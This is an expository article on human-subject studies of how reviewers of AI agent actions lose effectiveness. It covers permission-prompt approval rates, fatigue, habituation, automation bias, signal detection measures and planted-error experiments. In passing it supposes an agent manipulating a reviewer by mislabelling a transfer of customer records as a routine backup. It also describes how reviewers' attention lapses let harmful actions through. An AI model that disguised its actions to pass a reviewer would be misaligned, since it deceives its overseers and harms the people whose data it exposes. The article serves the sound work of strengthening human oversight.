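# Human-Subject Studies of How Reviewers of AI Agent Actions Degrade

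## What reviewers of AI agents do and how their work can get worse

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks for a person by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text that its user can ignore, an agent can edit files, install software, send messages and spend money. Some of its mistakes are hard or impossible to undo, so the companies that build agents often let a person check what the agents do. This person, the reviewer, approves or refuses actions before the agent takes them, or inspects the results afterwards.

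Human review is protective only while the reviewer's judgment remains sound. Psychologists, security researchers and engineers who study how people work with machines have found several ways this judgment weakens. More recently, a few groups have begun to study reviewers of AI agents by showing people a stream of agent requests, some of them harmful, and recording which ones they approve.

### What people review

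Much of what researchers know about everyday review comes from software development. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result.

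Reviewers judge action requests, plans and finished work. An action request, or permission prompt, is a single step the agent proposes, such as running a command or deleting a file. A plan is the agent's outline of how it will do a task. Finished work is whatever the agent hands back, such as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of code changes into a project.

Action requests are short and frequent, and they can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

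Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

Finished work takes the longest to review, and by then any damage has been done. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent in real time. Some complained that they had to reread everything after each correction because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, includes waiting as a separate stage, during which some developers supervise other agents and others do unrelated things. A reviewer may therefore have to recall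 the task before judging the work.

### Two hundred requests and four outcomes

A developer might work with a coding agent for two hours and answer 200 action requests, one every 36 seconds on average. 196 of them are harmless, such as running the tests, editing a file in the project, or fetching a standard package. The other four are harmful, and one comes in each half hour. The first would delete a folder outside the project, the second would discard a colleague's only copy of some work, the third would upload a file of passwords to a public site, and the fourth would send customer records to an outside address. The developer doesn't know how many requests are harmful or when they will come.

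The volume is realistic, since Anthropic says developers make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. The 2% share of harmful requests is probably much higher than in ordinary work, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Developer refuses | Developer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request (4)** | Caught error | Missed error |
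| **Harmless request (196)** | False refusal | Correct approval |

Suppose a developer reviews 200 requests from an agent, and four of them are harmful. A developer who approves everything decides correctly 196 times, or 98% of the time, but stops none of the harmful requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 98% of the requests, as would one who refused four harmless requests and approved all four harmful ones. Overall accuracy and approval rate are therefore poor measures of whether a reviewer catches harmful requests.

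The 97% approval rate in Claude Code has the same weakness. Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if about 3% deserved refusal, so the rate is weak evidence that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic reads it that way and may well be right. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command, is much better evidence because the right answer was known. Researchers know the right answer in such studies because they insert the harmful requests or defects themselves, which are called planted errors.

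Refusing a harmless request (a false refusal) is also an error. A developer who refuses all 200 requests catches every harmful one but gets no work done. There are therefore separate formal measures for a reviewer's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (sensitivity) and general readiness to refuse (criterion).

### Five causes of the same mistake

Suppose the developer catches the first three harmful requests and approves the fourth. There are at least five possible causes.

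Mental fatigue is one reason reviewers' work can get worse. It builds up with sustained effort, carries over to other tasks, and fades with rest. People watching for rare events also detect fewer of them over time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Habituation is narrower, in that a person's response to one repeated stimulus weakens and returns when the stimulus changes. A developer who no longer takes in the approval box may still be fully alert to everything else on the screen.

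Misplaced trust in an automated system takes two forms. Complacency is trusting the system and therefore checking it less than its error rate and the seriousness of its errors warrant. Automation bias is following the system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Time pressure can spoil the judgment of someone who is rested, attentive and suspicious, because it leaves too little time to check.

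Manipulation is influence that works by misleading a person or bypassing their reasoning. For example, an agent might label the transfer of customer records as a routine backup.

All five end with the reviewer clicking "approve", and in practice they occur together. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests kept looking alike. Another, with three hours left to deliver, would read nothing. Others relaxed after the agent had performed reliably several times. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.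 This figure does not separate those causes.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that reviewers may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, and they warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. Their evidence is self-reported, so it can show that practitioners recognise these causes but not how many errors each one leads reviewers to miss.

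The distinction matters because each cause may need a different remedy. A rest break should help a tired reviewer but do little for one rushing to meet a deadline. A redesigned prompt may regain the attention of a reviewer who has habituated to the old one but leave misplaced trust unchanged. An employer who knows only that reviewers miss more errors in the second hour could pay for breaks, new prompts or extra staff without fixing the problem. A useful study therefore has to separate the causes as well as record the failure. It should also allow for causes that act together, since a tired reviewer may rely more on the agent's own description of its actions.

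### From control rooms to coding agents

The concern is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who see the operator as unreliable try to automate the job, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator is typically left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

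Bainbridge argued that automation undermines operators' ability both to monitor a plant and to take it over. Skills decay without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice just when the plant needs unusual actions. Citing vigilance research from 1950, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She added that operators will not properly monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person can, the person has no way to check those decisions as they happen.

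The half-hour limit does not apply directly to the developer with 200 requests, who has to respond every 36 seconds rather than watch a dial that rarely changes. The point about reliable systems applies better, because by the end of the session the developer has seen nearly 200 harmless requests. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter and colleagues returned to Bainbridge's list three decades later and found the ironies still present, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

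Recent changes in coding agents also fit Bainbridge's warning that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts. In August 2026, Anthropic began using an automated check by default in new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and the session falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Fewer requests now reach a person, and those that do are likely to be harder. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

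Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to agents and make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." On their account, users have to get a task done and supervise the agent doing it at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Over time, people who delegate work also lose the skills they would need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues further argue that if developers train agents on user approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these will weaken review even more.

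Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while a multi-step plan is under way. They agree that better explanations and logs help but don't consider them sufficient, because reading an explanation uses the same attention that is already depleted, and explanations can be wrong.

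This position paper draws together research on older forms of automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' self-reports. It does not measure whether anyone's review of agent actions gets worse, so its central claim is best read as a hypothesis. The claim covers two very different timescales. A two-hour session can reveal fatigue or habituation, but loss of skill would take months to appear, and a study of it would need to follow the same people throughout.

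### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, so a coding agent does not qualify merely because it is an agent. Providers must supply each high-risk system in a way that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

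Paragraph 4(b) adds that overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too heavily on the system's output, a tendency it calls automation bias. The article does not mention fatigue, habituation, time pressure or manipulation. A person can also know about automation bias and still show it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is difficult to enforce.

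None of this applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from July 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of products regulated under the laws in Annex I. For most systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly.

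Regulators will need a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily do this. An inspector can verify that a stop button exists, but finding out whether a person would press it in time requires a study of people.

### How an experiment tells causes apart

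Suppose researchers suspect that time pressure makes developers miss harmful requests. They recruit 100 developers, give them all the same 200 requests, and randomly assign half of the developers to work under a strict deadline. The other half are in the control condition, which is the same except that the suspected cause, the deadline, is absent. Random assignment means that the two groups should on average be similar in experience, temperament and quality of sleep. If the group with the deadline misses clearly more harmful requests, the deadline is the likely reason.

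A between-person comparison puts different people in different conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study by Yan, is an example from research on agents. Participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some allowed or denied each action, some heard only about those the assistant was unsure of, and some set standing rules beforehand. The action descriptions were identical for everyone, so differences in wording cannot explain differences in what people let through. Salerno and colleagues report that the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative.

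A within-person comparison measures the same people more than once, for example in the developer's first hour and again in the second. It needs fewer participants because stable differences between people don't affect the result. However, the order of the requests can distort the result. If the fourth harmful request is also the hardest to recognise, a reviewer may miss it because of its difficulty rather than fatigue. Difficulty is then a confound, meaning something that varies along with the suspected cause and could produce the result by itself. Researchers can address this confound by shuffling the order of the harmful requests for each participant.

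Alternative explanations are harder to rule out in studies outside the laboratory. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers left fewer comments on specific lines of code. Yu and colleagues offer three explanations: reviewers had reasonably learned to trust the agents more, a growing backlog had pushed them towards approval, or they had habituated. They favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose.

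That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because better code would also attract fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the period. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people did not rise. This makes general leniency unlikely, but the same thing would happen if only the agents' code had improved. The strongest evidence against improvement is a statistical model in which a reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval and the calendar date hardly did, though for any one reviewer the two increase together. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality directly and could not establish a cause. When researchers plant the errors themselves, they know which approvals were mistakes.

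## Measuring decline by caught errors and wrong refusals

Once researchers know which requests are harmful, they can calculate two rates for each reviewer. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests refused. A company can calculate an approval rate from its logs without planting test requests, but that rate combines the other two, so the 97% approval rate in Claude Code could reflect either careful review or approving requests without checking them.

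A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Users may have grown more careless as the rate rose to 97%, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of prompts was also changing, because more users were writing rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had such rules by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, since users reject harmless plans too.

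### Suspicion and the point of refusal

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise harm from their willingness to refuse. Each request arouses some suspicion, and the amount varies even among harmless requests because some look odd and the reviewer's attention fluctuates. A graph of how many harmless requests arouse each level of suspicion would form a bell curve. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, so they would form a second bell curve further to the right, overlapping the first.

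The reviewer refuses any request that seems more suspicious than a certain level, called the criterion. The catch rate is the share of the harmful curve above the criterion, and the false refusal rate is the share of the harmless curve above it. A reviewer who lowers the criterion catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. To catch more harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, the reviewer has to get better at telling the two apart, so that the curves overlap less.

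Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To calculate it, researchers use a function called z, which converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that, for a reviewer of requests, become:

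d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion c is 0 when it lies midway between the two peaks. The reviewer is reluctant to refuse when c is positive and refuses readily when it is negative.

These signs depend on what the researcher counts as a "hit". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models, counts rejecting an error as a hit, which matches the formulas above. If a researcher instead counted approving a harmless request as a hit, d′ would stay the same but c would change sign. Some authors also leave out the minus sign, so a reader should check both conventions before comparing two studies.

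### One fall in the catch rate, two explanations

Suppose a reviewer starts the session with a catch rate of 80% and a false refusal rate of 10%. Since z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. Later the catch rate drops to 60%. How to interpret this drop depends on whether the false refusal rate also changed. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of requests are harmful.

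| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Later, more lenient | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Later, less able to tell | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 79% |

The lenient reviewer can still tell requests apart as well as before but needs more suspicion before refusing. That reviewer could return to an 80% catch rate with the same 10% false refusals as before. Clearer instructions about when to refuse, or a design in which refusing takes less of the developer's time, might be enough.

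The reviewer whose d′ has fallen to 1.1 would have to refuse about 40% of harmless requests to catch 80% of harmful ones again. Telling this reviewer to be more careful would mostly stop useful work. Rest, a lighter load or more informative prompts are better options because they might restore the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An employer watching for rising approval rates would miss this decline, since the reviewer's approvals have gone down.

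Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, meaning how readily inspectors call an item faulty. Employers therefore adopted remedies that would have failed if inspectors had instead lost sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty items from good ones.

A criterion can also shift while overall performance looks unchanged. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without help. The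 criterion of those who used the exploration tools did not differ significantly from that of the unaided group. The criterion result is evidence that recommendations change how people decide. The d′ result is weaker because each person made only ten judgments in training and ten in the test, too few to rule out a modest difference in sensitivity.

In Anthropic's experiment, each paid tester saw one planted command, and Anthropic reports that 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers, so the fall could reflect lower sensitivity (d′) or a shift in criterion. If testers wrongly refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If their false refusals dropped from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9 and only the criterion moved. The two accounts differ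 by roughly one wrong refusal per 50 prompts.

### When the formulas mislead

The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and a reviewer who sees only four harmful requests will often catch all or none of them. One common correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov call loglinear, adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, separately for harmful and harmless requests. With this correction, a developer who catches all four harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones has a d′ of 4.1. If the developer misses one harmful request, d′ drops to 3.3, so a single decision can look like a large loss of ability.

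The correction can also produce a meaningless d′. A developer who approves all 200 requests unread has a true d′ of 0, but the corrected catch rate is 0.5 out of 5, or 10%, and the corrected false refusal rate is 0.5 out of 197, or about 0.25%. These rates give a respectable d′ of 1.5 because there are only four harmful requests and 196 harmless ones. Most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0, and this exception matters a great deal in a study of approval prompts.

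If a developer sees two harmful requests an hour, their hourly catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. That is too coarse to measure one person's decline, so researchers must plant more errors or compare groups. Pooling people's answers before calculating d′ is reasonable only if those people have similar sensitivity and criteria.

Sensitivity is hard to measure when false refusals are too rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a reviewer who wrongly refuses almost nothing at the start cannot make many fewer false refusals later. If this reviewer becomes more lenient, the catch rate falls while the false refusal rate stays near zero, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that did not happen.

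*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that suggests a solution. Participants looked for words naming four-legged animals, and some of them also saw lures, which were words for animals without four legs. Sensitivity appeared to decline over time when the researchers compared answers to all words. When they compared only four-legged animals with lures, the decline disappeared but the change in criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that false alarms at the floor can create a spurious loss of sensitivity, but they reject the broader suggestion that sensitivity rarely declines. In a study of coding agents, a lure might be a command that deletes a temporary folder inside the project, which looks much like a harmful command that deletes a folder outside it.

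The formulas also assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they aren't, d′ changes even when only the criterion has moved. Harmful requests might well vary more than harmless ones, since some are blatant and others disguised. Researchers cannot test this with approve-or-refuse answers, but they can if reviewers rate how likely each request is to be harmful, say from 1 to 6. They can then plot the catch rate against the false refusal rate, with each rating as the criterion. The area under the plotted curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. The drawback is that a developer rating 200 requests is doing a different job from the one the study set out to examine.

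Some approval decisions may not fit the theory. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that when two categories are distinct and easy to read, errors probably come from guesses or slips rather than from noisy evidence. A reviewer who has read a command that plainly uploads a password file has little to be uncertain about, but much more is uncertain when a setup script's contents are unknown.

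Finally, the calculation is only as accurate as the labels. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs, and shows that researchers who study unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. Harm in agent requests is similarly hard to label, because deleting a branch of code is correct if the user asked for its removal but a mistake if the user wanted to keep it. When Anthropic graded real sessions, it therefore scored how explicitly the user had asked for an action as well as how severe the harm was. With only four harmful requests, one disputed label affects a quarter of the catch rate. Researchers can reduce this risk by having several experts label the requests before the study and analysing any disputed requests separately.

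### Answers given without looking

A reviewer may also miss a harmful request without judging it. Psychologists call this a lapse, an answer that does not depend on what is on the screen. A person who lapses in a laboratory task may often guess either way, but a developer will nearly always approve, since approval lets the work continue.

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example keeps the original sensitivity and criterion but approves a quarter of all requests without reading them. The catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the false refusal rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. The formulas give a d′ of 1.7 and a c of 0.6, which would suggest weaker judgment and greater leniency, even though neither has changed for the requests the reviewer reads. Better explanations in the prompt would not help with the requests the reviewer doesn't read.

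As Gyles and colleagues note, two numbers are too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses, so researchers need more than the catch rate and the false refusal rate. They need harmful requests that range from subtle to blatant, so that they can plot the catch rate against how obvious the danger is. A change in criterion moves this curve sideways, while a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive reviewer misses even the most blatant requests. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) uses a related method on language models, in which the slope of a fitted curve corresponds to d′ and its crossing point to c.

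Studies of people watching for rare signals have used such curves with mixed results. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last blocks of a visual task among 99 young adults. By the last block, participants had a more conservative criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. A commentary on that study, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found changes in criterion and lapses but not in sensitivity. It suggests that sensitivity fell in the earlier study because participants had to hold a standard in memory. A reviewer's sensitivity could therefore depend on whether they have to remember what the agent is supposed to be doing.

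Changes in a reviewer can also offset each other. In the study by Gyles and colleagues, participants saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged which of two sources they came from. From the first four minutes to the last four, lapses became more common but participants' estimates of the readings became more precise, so their answers changed only modestly. A steady catch rate is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer hasn't changed.

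A simpler check is to include a few requests so obviously dangerous that anyone paying attention would refuse them. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes such "catch trials" as a way to estimate how often participants lapse, because a single answer doesn't show whether a participant lapsed. But *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that low sensitivity can also produce errors on the easiest items in a test. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that the company calls clearly dangerous. Many probably never read it, but others may have read it without knowing what it would do. Response times or eye tracking could help distinguish the two groups.

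### Many answers from the same people

An experiment in which 100 developers each answer 200 requests produces 20,000 answers, but the answers are not independent, because some developers refuse more requests of every kind and some requests alarm nearly everyone. An analysis that treats them as independent will usually overstate how certain the result is.

A mixed-effects logistic model deals with both kinds of repetition. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for models of this family as an alternative to calculating a separate score for each person. In its simplest form, a model of decline between the first and second hour might be:

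log-odds of refusal = a + b × harmful + t × late + k × (harmful × late) + person + request

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusal to the chance of approval. "Harmful" is ½ for harmful requests and −½ for harmless ones, and "late" is 0 in the first hour and 1 in the second. In the first hour, a is the general readiness to refuse and b is the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The other two numbers measure decline, where t is the change in that readiness and k is the change in that ability.

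t is about −1.1 and k is 0.3 for the reviewer who became lenient, while t is about −0.1 and k is −1.8 for the one who became less able to tell errors from correct actions. The lenient reviewer has a small positive k because the logistic curve differs slightly in shape from the bell curve behind d′. Replacing the log-odds with z makes the match exact, so that b equals d′ and a equals −c.

The "person" term allows developers to differ in how readily they refuse, and researchers can add terms for differences in how well developers tell requests apart and how fast their performance declines. The "request" term accounts for differences in difficulty. Because the model estimates everyone together, it pulls extreme individual results towards the average, so a developer who catches four out of four does not receive an infinite score. The basic model does not account for lapses, so researchers who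 expect many need to add a lapse rate, as Gyles and colleagues did.

Adding more developers to a study cannot make up for testing too few kinds of harm. If all 100 developers see the same four harmful requests, the researchers have 400 answers but only four examples of harmful behaviour, so they will learn little about how developers respond to other kinds. Drawing each developer's harmful requests from a larger pool would address this without giving participants more work.

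Researchers can use a simpler method when a task allows many trials. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an experiment with ten blocks of 90 trials over 18 minutes. The researchers calculated d′ and c for each block and fitted mixed-effects models to those scores. Sensitivity fell over time, but it fell less among participants who received feedback on their performance. Two harmful requests an hour would be too few to calculate these scores block by block.

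### Errors of unequal weight

A catch rate gives the same weight to a lost folder as to a leak of customer records. Researchers can correct this by assigning each harmful request a severity score and calculating the share of total severity that the reviewer stopped. Suppose the folder scores 3, the colleague's only copy of some work 5, the password file 8 and the customer records 9, for a total of 25. A developer who misses only the folder and one who misses only the customer records both have a catch rate of 75%, but the first has stopped 88% of the total severity and the second 64%.

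Anthropic's review of real sessions scored harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Such a scale ranks harms, but a 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5. Hours of recovery work or financial loss would make better weights where researchers can estimate them. Researchers should fix the weights before seeing any answers and also report the unweighted catch rate, because different weights could reverse a comparison between two reviewers.

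The best criterion also depends on how serious each kind of error is. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formula for when both kinds are equally serious: the ideal c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, divided by d′. When 2% of requests are harmful and d′ is 2.1, the ideal c is about 1.8, and a reviewer who adopted it would catch only 22% of harmful requests. If missing a harmful request is 49 times as serious as refusing a harmless one, the ideal c falls to 0, with a catch rate of 86% and a false refusal rate of 14%. A leaked customer database could easily be worse than 49 wrong refusals. In ordinary work, harmful requests are much rarer than 2%, so some drift towards approval may be sensible, and researchers can call it a decline only after they have stated how serious each kind of error is.

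## What behaviour, self-reports and body signals reveal about review

The developer with 200 requests gives researchers only four chances to measure a catch rate, by seeing whether a harmful request gets through. But researchers can also record how long the developer takes on every request and what they open, click or type. They can ask developers how carefully they checked, and can record their eye movements and heart rate. If any of these measures rose and fell with the catch rate, researchers could use it to follow a decline minute by minute. Employers could also use it to look for a decline in ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance which requests are harmful.

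In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected most of these measures in one experiment with planted errors, and distinguished three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is reviewers' own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what reviewers visibly do to find evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. This is a strict version of the catch rate, since noticing a defect without fixing it does not count as a success.

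### Six tasks with a coding agent

The experiment had 36 participants, 23 of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with an agent that wrote code directly into the file. Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. A visible failure made an automated check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. A silent defect passed the check, so participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or running their own tests. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the check covered only basic functionality. They counterbalanced the order of the three conditions across participants and showed people their results after the first round.

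In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Participants who reran the supplied example saw nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance would not have been zero.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that there might be a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. The paper doesn't report how often participants wrongly changed correct code, so the rise could reflect a shift in criterion, higher sensitivity (d′) or both. The type of defect mattered more than the round. Participants resolved the refund defect 75% of the time, but resolved one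 that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking only 8% of the time.

### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages to the agent, their test code and the interaction logs to reconstruct what participants did in all 71 silent-defect cases.

| Stage reached | Cases | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
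| Did some checking beyond the automated check | 65 | 6 relied on the automated check alone |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks, and 2 resolved the defect by another route |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 did not manage a repair |

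Including the two cases that took another route, there were 28 repairs. In 23 of the 43 failures, people did check, but only in a generic way, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI tools said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user's replies amounted to "yes", "no" or "fix this".

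A count of checks would have been a poor measure of review, because participants did some extra checking in 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share of defects they resolved nearly doubled. Their checks were relevant in 63% of cases in the second round, up from 50%, and they recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant.

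Whether a check could have exposed the defect was far more informative. Participants repaired the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had produced revealing evidence, and in only 2 of the other 36. However, researchers have to know what the defect is before they can classify a check as revealing. The classification also takes judgment, and two coders agreed on 75% of a sample.

Studies of approval prompts may be able to avoid this problem. When an agent asks to run a setup script, opening the script is a relevant check whether or not the script is harmful. When it asks to delete a folder, the developer should check where the folder is and what it contains. Researchers could define such checks for every type of request before the session, then record how often developers make them across all 200 requests.

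### One visible failure and the next defect

Because the order of conditions varied, Dissanayake and colleagues could also examine whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Twelve participants met a silent defect immediately after a visible failure, once in each round, and resolved 12 of 24. For another six, one task with correct code came between the failure and the defect, and they resolved 1 of 11. Perhaps the failure made participants more careful and a single success undid that, which would fit older accounts of automation complacency.

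The result is only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge, because the second group had just six people. Nearly all of them contributed two of the group's 11 cases, so the cases are not independent, and one or two weak programmers could have lowered the repair rate substantially. Two more repairs would have raised it from 9% to 27%. A test that treated each participant as a unit gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But participants resolved close to 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure, so the effect appears only when the later cases are split by what happened in between.

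Even if the effect is real, it would give the developer with 200 requests little protection. Refusing an obviously harmful request might sharpen the developer's attention for the next one or two, but dozens of harmless requests would follow before the next harmful one.

### Confidence and thoroughness

Participants in the experiment rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each task. They chose 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to resolve (79%). In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones. In the second round, after participants had seen their earlier results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Less experienced programmers resolved fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

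In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found the same problem in a task with no agent to supervise. Eighty-six programmers judged AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

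Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Kaufman and Murali had participants judge some assertions without an explanation and others with explanations of varying quality. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99) but judged fewer assertions correctly (54% against 63%). That gap in accuracy is only descriptive, but participants did significantly worse with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a similar effect among people checking a web-browsing agent's answers, several of whom accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In a later test with 12 other people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but also increased false confidence. A researcher who compared these displays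 by how confident reviewers felt could therefore choose the wrong one.

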